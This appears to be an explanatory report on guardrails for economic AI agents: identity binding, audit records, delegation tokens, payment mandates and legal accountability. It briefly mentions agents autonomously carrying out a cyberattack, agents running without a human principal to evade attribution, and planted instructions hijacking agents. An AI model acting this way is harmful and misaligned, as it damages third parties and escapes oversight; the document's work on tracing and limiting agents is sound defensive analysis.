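# Verification and accountability as guardrails against rapid harm from AI in the economy

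## What are these guardrails, and what harm are they meant to prevent?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions without a person approving each one. Businesses and individuals now use agents to buy goods, pay bills, file forms and negotiate, and their mistakes can affect suppliers, customers and bank accounts before anyone reviews them. Guardrails are protections outside the AI model that limit, expose or remedy the harm its actions cause. They include identities that link an agent to a responsible person, records that an outsider can check, spending limits, emergency stops, and legal rules about who pays for harm.

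### Agents and the people behind them

Most of today's agents combine a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with software that lets the model operate tools. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, an agent plans a step, acts through a tool such as a web browser, observes the result, and repeats. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents deal directly with the outside world, for instance with a flight-booking site, while chatbots deal only with their users. The paper adds that agents can work from vague instructions, unlike traditional software. That flexibility makes agents useful, but it also means that nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do.

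An agent is not a legal entity, so some person or company has to be responsible for it. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, and the deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use. These are often different parties. If a bank offers its customers a bill-paying agent, the bank is the deployer, each customer is a principal, and a third company may have built the model. After a bad payment, each of the three can plausibly blame the others. The bank may also be running thousands of instances of the agent at once, each with its own customer, permissions and history, so knowing which product made the payment is not enough to identify the instance.

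### Training the driver or building the road

Developers can make agents safer by changing the agents themselves, such as by training them to follow instructions, filtering their training data, and hardening them against people who try to trick them. Chan and colleagues call these measures system-level interventions and compare them to driver training. Road safety also depends on things outside the driver, such as traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras. The equivalent for AI is agent infrastructure, the shared technical systems and protocols outside agents that shape how they deal with people, institutions and other agents.

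One reason not to rely on training alone is that developers have trouble making models that resist manipulation, so a company that hands valuable tasks to an agent may want further assurance. Another is that developers can train only their own agents, while an open market mixes agents from many developers with people, shops and banks. A shop can't retrain a stranger's agent, but it can refuse to deal with one that lacks credentials. Chan and colleagues compare this to browsers flagging websites that don't use HTTPS, the secure web protocol. Such refusals would also give developers a reason to train their agents better.

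They sort agent infrastructure by three functions:

- **Attribution** ties actions and other information to a particular agent, its user or another party. It includes identity binding, which confirms a legal identity and links it to an agent or its actions, much as a licence plate and a registry link a car to a driver. It also includes agent IDs, which mark single running instances, and certificates about what an agent can do.
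- **Interaction** infrastructure shapes an agent's dealings while they happen. A payment service could give agents a separate channel and close it in an emergency without shutting out human customers. An oversight layer flags a doubtful action so that someone can reject it. Communication protocols and escrow-like commitment devices let agents work together and hold each other to agreements.
- **Response** covers what happens once something has gone wrong: systems for reporting incidents, and rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions.

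The traffic analogy makes these guardrails look more established than they are. Every driver encounters traffic lights, but an agent ID does nothing unless the shop the agent is dealing with can recognise it. A single company can benefit from oversight layers and rollbacks even if nobody else adopts them. Chan and colleagues propose research directions, which they support largely by analogy with existing systems, but they do not test any of them.

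Guardrails in the wider sense also include law, which Chan and colleagues exclude from their definition of infrastructure. Reid and colleagues observe that organisations have long limited each employee's permissions, barred any one person from both initiating and approving a major action, kept audit trails and vetted their suppliers, and that they can extend these guardrails to agents. Punishment is harder to extend, because firing or suing an agent has no deterrent effect and the agent's identity may be transient. Reid and colleagues conclude that each agent needs an identifiable party who is accountable for it.

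### From a record to a remedy

To answer for an agent is to be accountable for it. Scholars mostly start from Bovens's 2007 definition of accountability, quoted in *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024): an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a company's board, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) reduces this to the forum's three powers to request information, discuss it and sanction the actor. According to *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for language-model applications, accountability requires an actor, a forum, standards, implications and a process for explanation, and it fails if any of these is missing.

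An AI agent is a poor actor in this sense because, although it can generate an explanation and even an apology, it has nothing that a forum could take away. To be useful, accountability must therefore mean that an identifiable person or organisation has to explain a harm, bear consequences for it and put it right.

Identifying the responsible party takes evidence. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) imagine a company's agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email contained information it should not have disclosed. They argue that in most current systems, nobody could say with confidence what happened, whether it broke company policy, or who was responsible. They distinguish auditing, which is reconstructing events, from auditability, which is a system's capacity to produce and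 preserve enough trustworthy evidence for an audit. Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable.

In the email example, the customer's chance of a remedy depends on the company's records. If the company kept no record of the agent's actions and approvals, an investigator has no actions to attribute to anyone. If the record shows that the email went out but omits who instructed the agent or approved the text, the investigator still can't tell who was responsible. Either way, nobody has to answer for the leak, and the customer whose data leaked has no one to ask for a remedy. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) make the same point about agents in general, that people harmed by untraceable ones have no recourse. The US telecommunications agency NTIA described a similar chain for AI systems in its *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), in which information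 supports independent evaluation, and evaluation feeds into consequences such as liability and regulation.

Even a flawless record of what an AI system did does not guarantee a customer a refund. Nian and colleagues use "accountability" more narrowly than Bovens, to mean the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility. A customer could do both and still have no legal claim. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed tools for binding an agent to an identity do not resolve how to divide liability.

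A remedy doesn't always require attribution. Banks already void fraudulent payments, and a victim can get the money back even if nobody finds the fraudster. But this moves the loss to the bank or the merchant, and the fraudster faces no consequences.

Verification is separate from this chain. It means checking that an agent's output or action is correct and is what its principal wanted. An agent can place an order with a valid identity, a complete record and proper permission, and still order the wrong goods. An auditor who compares that order with the company's written rules will find that it complied. Only someone, or something, that knows what the company needed can find the mistake. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat the human capacity for such checks as the scarce resource in an economy full of agents.

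### Three speeds of harm

Harm from automated systems can take minutes or months to build up, and a guardrail that suits one case may be useless in another.

The fastest kind of harm is a single error repeated many times. The standard example predates AI agents. In late July 2012 Knight Capital, an American broker, incorrectly installed new code in the system that routed its orders to the stock market. According to the US securities regulator, the SEC (2013), the new code triggered a defective old function that Knight had left in place, and the router could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. In the first 45 minutes of trading on 1 August it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

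Before the market opened, an internal system had sent Knight's staff 97 emails that identified an error, but nobody acted on them (Knight had not designed them as alerts). The firm also lacked a control on orders leaving the router, such as one comparing them with the orders that had entered it. So the case supports automatic limits at least as strongly as it supports record-keeping. AI agents increase the risk of such failures. A thousand human buyers would rarely make the same mistake on the same morning, but as Reid and colleagues note, a company can start many instances of an agent from one specification, and they all share its flaws.

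A chain reaction needs more than one automated system. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube inside the country and accidentally sent out routing information that brought the site down worldwide. Chan and colleagues trace the accident to the internet's routing protocol, which lets any network claim to have a route to any other but offers no way to verify the claim. Language-model agents can pass errors along similarly, when one agent's faulty output becomes the next agent's input. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a three-stage system in which one agent planned, another executed and a third criticised. A flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

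Barrak's agents all belonged to one system, but when a chain of agents spans several companies, each firm's records may show only a sensible response to an outside message, and no firm can shut down the whole chain.

Slow harm comes from unchecked work that piles up. Catalini and colleagues use the term "hidden debt" for output that satisfies the visible measure but misses what people wanted. They predict this from an economic model, and nobody has measured the total. In one small case, Starbucks dropped an AI inventory agent within months of deploying it, after it miscounted stock and slowed down baristas (Rogelberg, 2026, *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*). A wrong count does little immediate damage, though it can distort later orders. Baristas can check a count against the shelf, but the only way to check an agent's contract summaries or expense classifications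 may be to redo the work, so errors can go unnoticed, and an emergency stop doesn't help until someone notices them.

Chan and colleagues explicitly exclude diffuse effects of AI, such as widespread unemployment, from the harms these guardrails are meant to prevent. If agents displace workers by doing exactly what their principals asked, there is no faulty action to trace or reverse. Chan and colleagues think the response to such effects has to be economic and political.

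### A purchasing agent goes wrong

Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent places 20 orders a minute, averaging $500 each. It commits the retailer to spending $10,000 a minute, or $600,000 an hour. One morning it begins ordering the wrong goods. The retailer is both principal and deployer, and it bought the agent from a software vendor. The suppliers see genuine orders from a customer they know, so they start shipping.

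The retailer is invented, but something similar has happened on a much smaller scale. In 2026, Andon Labs put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) relays the company's account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that called for fresh ones, and 6,000 napkins. Mona also placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026), Petersson of Andon Labs says earlier orders had probably dropped out of the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once.

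The sums were trivial, and the baristas put the odder purchases on display. Willison objects that the experiment also burdened outsiders who had never agreed to it. Suppliers received several emails headed "EMERGENCY" asking them to cancel or change orders, and the police had to send back a seating-permit application that included a sketch of a street Mona had never seen.

In the retailer's case, a supplier first needs to know that the retailer stands behind the agent sending the orders, and that it isn't dealing with an impostor. The next question is what the agent was allowed to do. The retailer may have issued a mandate, a signed and checkable statement of what the agent may buy, up to what amount and until when. A mandate that only limited the agent to buying stock, at up to $1,000 an order, would not stop the average wrong order.

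*AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes an investor who received 72 eggs that were not on his shopping list. When he asked the agent why, it replied that it could find no note explaining the choice. The agent also said the investor had checked out the cart himself, which would mean that a human step had failed to catch the mistake too.

The loss grows from the first wrong order until the orders stop, so it matters who can stop the agent and how quickly. If a manager takes 15 minutes to notice, the loss has already reached $150,000, and someone has to pay for it. The suppliers filled valid orders and will want their money, the retailer will blame the vendor, and the vendor may reply that the agent stayed within the limits the retailer set.

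## How can an agent's action be traced to a responsible person?

When the retailer's purchasing agent places an order, the supplier receives a message from a piece of software. Before shipping anything, the supplier wants to connect that message to a company it can invoice and, if necessary, sue. To do this, it needs to check that the company is real and reliably link the company to this particular running agent. Most proposals adapt tools that websites already use for people, mainly logins and digital certificates. These tools suit agents whose owners want suppliers to recognise them, but they help much less with undeclared agents and don't settle who is legally responsible.

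### Linking an agent to a legal identity

Identity binding starts with confirming who the legal person is. Banks already do this when they check new customers. Many websites run a weaker check by letting visitors log in with an existing account, such as a Google account, though this may show only that the same pseudonymous user has returned. Chan and colleagues point out that no comparable system exists for two agents that deal with each other, or for other parties, such as insurers, that might take on some of the responsibility.

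The second step, linking that identity to the agent, is also difficult. A developer could attach the owner's identity to an agent's output as metadata or a watermark, but people can strip out metadata and sometimes remove watermarks. It is also unclear how many actions each link should cover. Chan and colleagues think tying every mouse click to an agent is probably infeasible, and ask whether linking groups of actions would be better. For the retailer, a group might be everything the agent did to place one order.

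The person linked to an agent may be only partly to blame for what it does. If an employee runs the purchasing agent, a manager reviews its orders and the retailer employs them both, all three may bear some responsibility, and a link to any one of them gives an investigator a place to start. The link can also serve as evidence that the agent made a contract on the retailer's behalf. Linking agents to people also makes it harder for one person to pose as many. Chan and colleagues cite a fraudster who streamed synthetically generated music through multiple fake accounts and took millions of dollars from Spotify.

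### Certificates and agent IDs

A supplier may know who owns an agent and still want to know how the agent works. Chan and colleagues therefore propose certificates containing checkable claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use, how much autonomy it has, or how it handles confidential data. The user, the deployer or an outside auditor could make these claims. SSL certificates already do something similar for websites by backing up a site's claim to its domain name.

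Claims about agents are harder to verify than claims about domain names. Nobody can yet usefully bound the chance that an agent will ever break a safety rule, so Chan and colleagues want certificates to include only what evaluators can feasibly know. Claims about behaviour may also become more outdated the longer an agent runs. Certifiers can be unreliable too. The company TRUSTe, later TrustArc, certified websites' privacy policies but often carried out no checks. Edelman found in 2009 that websites with its certification were significantly less trustworthy than websites without it. Where customers can test the work directly, as with computer code, a test may be more useful than a certificate.

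An agent ID can bring this information together by including the instance's certificates and a link to its owner. If the purchasing agent spread its wrong orders over ten suppliers, the suppliers could tell from the shared ID that the ten problems had one source. The ID could also link the agent to any sub-agents it started to handle parts of the job. A supplier could use the ID to block the faulty instance and keep trading with the retailer's other instances. An IP address is a poor substitute because it can change and several users can share it.

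Anyone can copy an ID number, so an ID also needs cryptography. Usually, the agent signs its messages with a secret key, and the supplier checks each signature with the matching public key.

### What a delegation credential contains

A delegation credential adds evidence that a principal gave the agent permission to act. Two existing standards provide most of the technology for this. OpenID Connect lets one online service confirm to another who has logged in. OAuth lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and products, treats a delegated identity as a verifiable grant of permission that can be traced to a person or organisation with legal standing.

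At the retailer, a purchasing manager might log in to the company's login service and approve the agent for stock orders. The service would then give the agent a token, a small, digitally signed piece of data, and the agent would send it with each order.

| Part of the token | Example | What the supplier does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The retailer's login service | Checks the signature against the service's public key |
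| Principal | The retailer | Matches it to a customer account |
| Agent | Purchasing agent, instance 4071 | Files it with the order |
| Audience | This supplier's ordering system | Rejects tokens meant for other companies |
| Scope | Place stock orders | Refuses other requests, such as a change of bank details |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue | Rejects anything later |

The supplier can run these checks in a fraction of a second, but they are worth nothing unless it trusts the retailer's login service. Long-standing partners can arrange that between themselves. A shop that hears from a stranger's agent needs someone else to vouch for the issuer. (A mandate would add spending limits.)

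Tokens can be stolen. *Back to the Future*, a post on agent security from the US standards agency NIST, notes that an ordinary "bearer" token works for anyone who obtains it, and that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. A technique called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession requires the agent to prove, with each request, that it also holds the secret key matching the token, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

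### Narrowing and withdrawing permission

Suppose the purchasing agent starts a sub-agent to compare prices. If the purchasing agent passes on its own token, the sub-agent can place orders too. Instead, the purchasing agent can exchange its token at the login service for a narrower one, which might let the sub-agent read one supplier's catalogue for two minutes. Otsuka and colleagues describe the rule that each handover must narrow the set of permitted actions. Under this rule, a sub-agent can't gain powers that the manager didn't grant.

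Tracing an agent's action to a person is manageable inside one company. OAuth handles a single handover of permission well, but Otsuka and colleagues find that no deployed standard lets an outsider verify a chain of several. If the supplier's agent passes the retailer's order on to a haulier's agent, the haulier may see valid permission from the supplier but nothing about the retailer. Chan and colleagues add that an OAuth token belongs to one service, so it can't link an agent's activity across several suppliers. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* lists repeated delegation and agents that act for several users at once among the use cases for stronger authorisation. NIST mentions a specification called Transaction Tokens, which would carry the permission and its limits along the chain from one person or agent to the next.

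The simplest way to withdraw permission is to stop issuing tokens and let the old ones expire, but the agent can keep acting until they do. At its usual pace, the purchasing agent could use a ten-minute token to place another 200 orders, worth $100,000, after the manager had withdrawn approval. The supplier can prevent this by checking with the login service that the token is still valid before accepting each order. This adds a step to every sale, and orders stop if the login service goes down. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends a version of this check. Each agent would get a short-lived identity tied to verifiable facts, such as the signature of its current code and model, and the system would validate both the identity and the facts at every critical operation.

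A company could also ask a person to approve each new permission, but NIST's engineers warn of consent fatigue. Users who see too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading them, so their approval is weak evidence of what they wanted. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that the consent method in the OpenID Foundation's proposals can keep up with the number of actions autonomous agents take.

### Why agents are harder to identify than people

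An agent has no equivalent of a person's fingerprints, which stay the same across settings and over time. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things that an agent's "identity" could refer to: the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the process running on a particular machine, and the permission that a principal has delegated. Any of these can change while the others stay the same. For example, the retailer could switch its purchasing agent to a new model but keep the agent's name and permissions, and the supplier would then be dealing with different software under the same account.

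Copying is a more serious problem, because if someone copies an agent along with its secret key, both copies can sign orders as the same agent and no supplier can tell them apart. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce a limit of one instance without tying that instance to hardware. In practice, that means storing the key in a chip that never releases it, so a copy on another machine can't sign with it.

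Agents can also split into separate versions or merge with other agents, and some exist only briefly. Hadfield and colleagues want an ID system to track an agent's genealogy and permissions over time, whether the agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years. A 20-millisecond agent is gone before anyone reads its order, so an automatic process has to assign its identity, and the record has to outlast the agent. If agents from two companies merge, the record needs to include the ancestry of both, and someone has to decide whose permissions the merged agent keeps.

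Knowing for certain which agent placed an order would not explain why it did so. The same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so, as Otsuka and colleagues put it, a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. An attacker can also redirect an agent by planting instructions in text it reads. This changes neither the code nor the model, so a check on their signatures would still pass. The trail would correctly lead to the retailer, even though an outsider had caused the order.

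Standards bodies have not yet settled some basic questions about agent identity. In its draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), NIST asks the industry whether an agent's identity should be fixed or temporary, and whether to tie it to particular hardware or to an organisation.

### A licence plate for agents

Hadfield and colleagues proposed one method in August 2026, which came from a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI labs, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies. Before dealing with anyone, an agent registers with a third-party registry, which ties it to a legal person and gives it a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". Like a licence plate, the identifier reveals little about the owner by itself. A supplier who needs to find the owner sends a request to the registry.

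The word "pairwise" comes from existing login systems, where each service receives a different identifier for the same user so that services can't track someone by comparing records. Using strictly pairwise identifiers for agents would protect the retailer's privacy, but it would also prevent ten suppliers from noticing that their ten bad orders came from one agent. Only the registry could make that connection, so the tracing across platforms that Chan and colleagues hope for would depend on how quickly the registry responded.

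The registry would also store an agent profile, which other parties could consult if the agent allowed it. The profile would include a "bill of materials" listing the agent's underlying models, provider and past evaluations. It would also name the principal and specify what the agent may do and who approved those permissions. Other fields could cover industry-specific details or the agent's goals.

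The other party would decide how much of this to check. Hadfield and colleagues compare the choice to human transactions, where people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash. A supplier might ignore identity for a $50 order, confirm that the agent has an identifier for a $500 order, and ask for the principal's identity and authorisation for a $50,000 order. Under the proposal, agents would face stricter requirements to open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials.

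Hadfield and colleagues say that this needs no new law or government body and could start with companies adopting existing and proposed standards. That makes the scheme easy to launch but also easy to avoid. Owners with something to hide have the least reason to register their agents, and they won't do so unless enough businesses turn unregistered agents away. A supplier that turns one away loses a sale, but banks and chip-rental companies have more to fear from a bad customer, so they seem more likely to require registration.

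The registry also has to check its registrants properly. Otherwise, a fraudster can register an agent to a shell company and get a valid registration that doesn't lead to a responsible person. The case of TRUSTe shows that an organization can issue seals of approval without doing the checks they are supposed to certify.

### Who gets to see the owner?

A system that can trace agents to their owners can also collect information about what the owners do. Records of the purchasing agent's activity would interest the retailer's competitors, and a personal agent's records might include medical appointments. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity can endanger people's safety, hinder whistleblowing and discourage people from expressing new ideas. Leaked records could also help attackers pick out valuable targets and learn which websites an agent often visits, so they know where to plant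 malicious instructions. Hadfield and colleagues add that even people who use no agents may have to prove to websites that they are human.

Both groups reply that tracing doesn't require publishing names. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could keep the identity and reveal it only when necessary, much as internet providers share user information in response to a criminal investigation. The intermediary could also confirm that a real person is responsible for the agent without naming anyone. Hadfield and colleagues propose data escrow, in which a neutral third party stores the sensitive data and discloses some or all of it through due process of law if the agent has caused harm.

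China's national identity layer for agents reportedly has a split-knowledge design, which hides an owner's identity from businesses but lets a lawful authority recover it. Splitting knowledge generally means dividing information between holders so that none of them can use it alone. This can protect a customer from a business that wants to identify them, or from a leak at one of the holders. It protects a whistleblower who fears the authority itself less, and how much depends on who counts as a lawful authority and what it has to show before it gets the name.

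These replies answer much of the objection for everyday dealings, but they concentrate the risk in whoever stores the names. Escrow also makes tracing slower and more expensive. A supplier with a $10,000 dispute may decide that a court application isn't worth the trouble, in which case the retailer in practice remains anonymous. Chan and colleagues accept that identity binding may not suit every use of agents.

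### Agents inside someone else's login

All of these schemes assume that an agent identifies itself as an agent, but many don't. If a customer lets an agent use a browser that is already logged in to a shop, the shop sees the customer's usual account and device, and no agent credential. NIST's engineers say that people commonly give agents their own login details. They think that consumer services face a harder problem than employers, because a shop has little or no control over its customers' agents and may struggle to tell them from people. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, is looking at giving agents separate credentials bound to a user's identity, but that work is at an early stage.

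In such a case the action can be traced to a person, but the shop's records can't show whether that person or the agent took it. If the investor who received 72 unwanted eggs had shared a login with his agent, the shop couldn't have determined which of them checked out the cart. Nor could a shop tell a customer who truthfully denied placing an order from one who was lying.

Shops can try to detect undeclared agents, but the methods are weak. Chan and colleagues report that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out bots, tend to be unreliable. They also suggest monitoring visitors more closely if they act faster than people usually do, though a developer could slow the agent down. Requiring IDs from all software is probably infeasible for any service that also deals with traditional programs, which don't have them.

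Businesses aren't much better at identifying their own agents. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having independent identities, 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software, and the rest let agents inherit the credentials of human staff. A shared key doesn't identify which agent used it, so an investigator may be able to trace an action only as far as the company. NIST's engineers want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. They also argue that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is the easy one.

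Criminals have stronger reasons to avoid identification than busy customers do. Hadfield and colleagues worry about people who deploy agents and hide their involvement, and about agents with no human principal that run on poorly monitored computers. They point out that cryptocurrencies have no built-in way to identify users, so strict checks at banks could lead such agents to use cryptocurrencies instead. Investigators eventually traced the July 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face to OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out autonomously, but Hadfield and colleagues expect some future attacks to be harder to attribute.

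### Evidence at scale

The November 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, which independent experts prepare for governments, concluded that it was too early to say whether such schemes work at scale. Publications since then mostly support that judgement. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources in April 2026 and found no single standard that covers the whole life of an agent's identity. Authentication was the most mature part. Companies were already selling products that issue and check agent identities, but these used incompatible credential formats, so one company's system may be unable to read another's credentials.

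The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, told NIST in March that the identity systems agents rely on were still maturing, and that users and agents expected more from them than developers had built. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that the US government did not yet have a unified system across its agencies for identifying agents. Hadfield and colleagues, also in August, called current efforts early-stage.

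NIST's engineers are more optimistic about the foundations. They think businesses can already issue short-lived, narrowly limited credentials using established standards, and that the main failing is that businesses don't do so. The agency promised a follow-up on the principles of durable design, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) continued the series in October. Such guidance can help a company identify its own agents, but judging whether investigators can trace other people's agents would require figures on how often they reached the right party, how long they took, and how many agents stayed outside the scheme.

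### Permission and legal responsibility

Even if the supplier receives a valid token from a correctly identified agent, it still doesn't know who is legally responsible, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026). Current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation, but not under what legal authority it acted, whether somebody validly granted that authority, or who must answer for the result. The paper calls this the legal attribution gap. The term covers benefits as well as harms, since it can be equally unclear who owns the data and other valuable things that an agent produces.

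The purchasing manager, for instance, may have had no authority to commit the retailer to more than $5,000 a day. The login service issued the token anyway, because nobody had entered that limit, and the supplier shipped $150,000 worth of goods. The retailer can argue that the manager exceeded their authority, and the manager can blame the software vendor for how it set up permissions. The token is good evidence of what happened, but it doesn't establish who is responsible.

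Blycha and colleagues propose to close the gap with a registry that would list each AI system as a legal object tied to one or more identified legal persons. Each entry would include legal terms that software can read, and the system would check every act against those terms as the agent performed it. A supplier could then find out before shipping which company is responsible for the agent. The design is ambitious and unproven. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among the open questions, and they count participants outside the framework among its limits.

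They may also understate what existing law can do. They cite *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal reached that result without a registry. Hadfield and colleagues also think existing law can hold people accountable for agents without making the agents legal persons. But in the Air Canada case, everyone knew whose chatbot it was. When agents from several companies have contributed to a loss, a court first has to reconstruct who did what. Blycha and colleagues argue that ordinary legal processes could not follow the evidence.

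Companies that know each other can narrow the gap by contract. The retailer could agree in advance to honour every order that arrives with a token from its login service, even if the order exceeds the manager's internal limits. A shop dealing with a stranger's agent has no such agreement.

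## How can a shop or a bank tell what an agent is allowed to buy?

A shop can accept a card from a stranger because the card network's rules set out in advance who bears the loss if the sale is fraudulent. Those rules are designed for purchases in which a person clicks "buy". Payment companies are now extending them to agents by using mandates, which are records of what an agent may buy that shops and banks can check before money moves. Mandates work well for limits that a computer can test, such as a maximum price or a named shop. They help much less when the agent has misunderstood the shopper, and they don't determine who bears the loss.

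### One purchase from start to finish

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, covers purchases that a shopper approves on the spot and purchases that an agent completes alone. Suppose a shopper asks her agent to buy a particular pair of running shoes if the price falls below $100, and then goes to work.

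1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. One describes the shoes and the conditions for buying them, and the other names a card and a budget. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary software with no language model, shows both to the shopper. She approves with a fingerprint, and the software signs the mandates with her secret key. They include the agent's public key, so other agents can't use them.
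2. Two days later the price drops to $92. The agent fills a basket, and the shop sends back a signed description of the goods and the price.
3. The agent writes two "closed" mandates for this exact purchase and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the shop's description, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the goods or the price.
4. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks the purchase against the shopper's budget and issues a payment token for it, sometimes after consulting the card network.
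5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks the basket against the shopper's conditions, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket.
6. The bank that issued the card approves the charge, and the shop gets its money as in any card sale. The shop and the processor each sign a receipt.

If a check fails, the sale stops and the agent receives a signed error. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* adds that a shop that isn't sure its goods match the shopper's request can ask her to come back and confirm. A shopper who is present from the start sees the final basket and signs for it herself.

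Every check runs in ordinary code that gives the same answer each time. This matters because payment systems depend on predictable rules and agents are unpredictable, as the International Monetary Fund observed in an April note described in *‘Know your agent’* (Gordon, 2026). AP2's designers also assume that the agent may be an attacker, so it carries signed documents that it can't alter without detection.

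The weakest step is the first, in which the agent writes the mandate. The specification doesn't cover how the agent should work out what the shopper wants, so the main protection against a misunderstanding is her glance at the approval screen. AP2 also lets the company behind the agent sign with its own key instead of the shopper, if that company is on a list of trusted providers. The mandate is then the company's word that she agreed, which is awkward evidence in a dispute over a mistake by the company's own agent.

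The specification also forbids an agent from using an open mandate for a second purchase unless the first attempt was rejected. A hijacked agent may ignore that rule, so the credential provider needs to watch for repeated use of the same mandate.

### How the Visa and Mastercard schemes differ

Mastercard developed its own mandate format, *Verifiable Intent* (2026), with Google and designed it to work with AP2. The format is still a draft and has three signed layers. The first ties a card to a key on the shopper's device and lasts about a year. The second contains the shopper's limits and lasts between 24 hours and 30 days when the agent acts alone. The third is the agent's signature on the finished purchase and expires after about five minutes. A thief who copied only the third layer would have little time to use it, but one who stole the second layer and the agent's key could keep shopping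 within the limits until the second layer expired.

Mastercard says software can enforce limits on the amount, the payee and the merchant, while the product's name, brand, colour and size are included for information. In its example, a shopper wants a racket and some balls for under $300 from Tennis Warehouse. The system can enforce the choice of shop and the $300 limit, but it can't judge whether the racket suits her.

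Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly helps merchants identify the agent. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, an approved agent signs its request, and the merchant's main job is to validate the signature. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that the signature comes with information about whether the agent means to browse or buy, whether its user already has an account with the shop, and, optionally, payment details. Merchants check all this against Visa's registry of approved agents.

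A shop may leave these checks to its internet provider. In *Securing agentic commerce*, Lohe and Allen explain how their company, Cloudflare, does this. It fetches the agent's public key from the network's directory, checks that the message has not expired or been sent before, and verifies the signature. Mastercard's Agent Pay identifies agents the same way, and Mastercard is adding Verifiable Intent to it.

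| | AP2 (v0.2) | Verifiable Intent (draft v0.1) | Trusted Agent Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the shopper authorise this basket and payment? | Did the agent stay within the shopper's limits? | Is this an approved agent, and for which customer? |
| Who signs | The shopper or a trusted agent provider, then the agent | The card provider, the shopper, then the agent | The agent |
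| How long it lasts | As short a time as the task allows | Up to 30 days for the limits, five minutes for the purchase | One hour in Cloudflare's example |

A shop could use Visa's check to decide whether to admit an agent and an AP2 mandate to decide whether to sell to it.

### Know your agent

Before opening an account, a bank has to confirm who the customer is and what sort of activity to expect, so that it can spot money laundering later. The industry calls this "know your customer", and "know your agent" extends it to software. In Gordon's report, Zhuoqun Bian of Ant Digital Technologies, part of the Chinese payments group Ant, wants banks to identify the agent, its owner and whoever authorised it.

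The banking model fits only partly, because a bank can rely on one identity check for a long time, while an agent's permission may cover a single purchase and expire that afternoon. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, therefore recommends checking every request that matters. The service first verifies the signature of whoever runs the agent. It then confirms that the agent has permission from the person it acts for to take this exact action, and that the permission is still valid. Finally, it applies its own limits, such as a cap or asking the person to confirm again before anything irreversible, and sends them a receipt.

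The service's own limits matter most when an agent uses a customer's login without disclosing that it is an agent. Loosemore advises treating a valid login only as evidence that someone controls the account. Loosemore thinks early payment schemes show that signed permissions can work, but doesn't know whether they will also work for benefits, health or housing.

### Pilots and a joint framework

Existing fraud controls can stop legitimate agents as well as criminals. Lev Brodsky of the payments company FinteqHub says that a 3 a.m. purchase from a cloud server, with no sign of a human on the website, looks like fraud but is routine for an agent. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) quotes Brodsky and describes two pilots that try to solve the problem.

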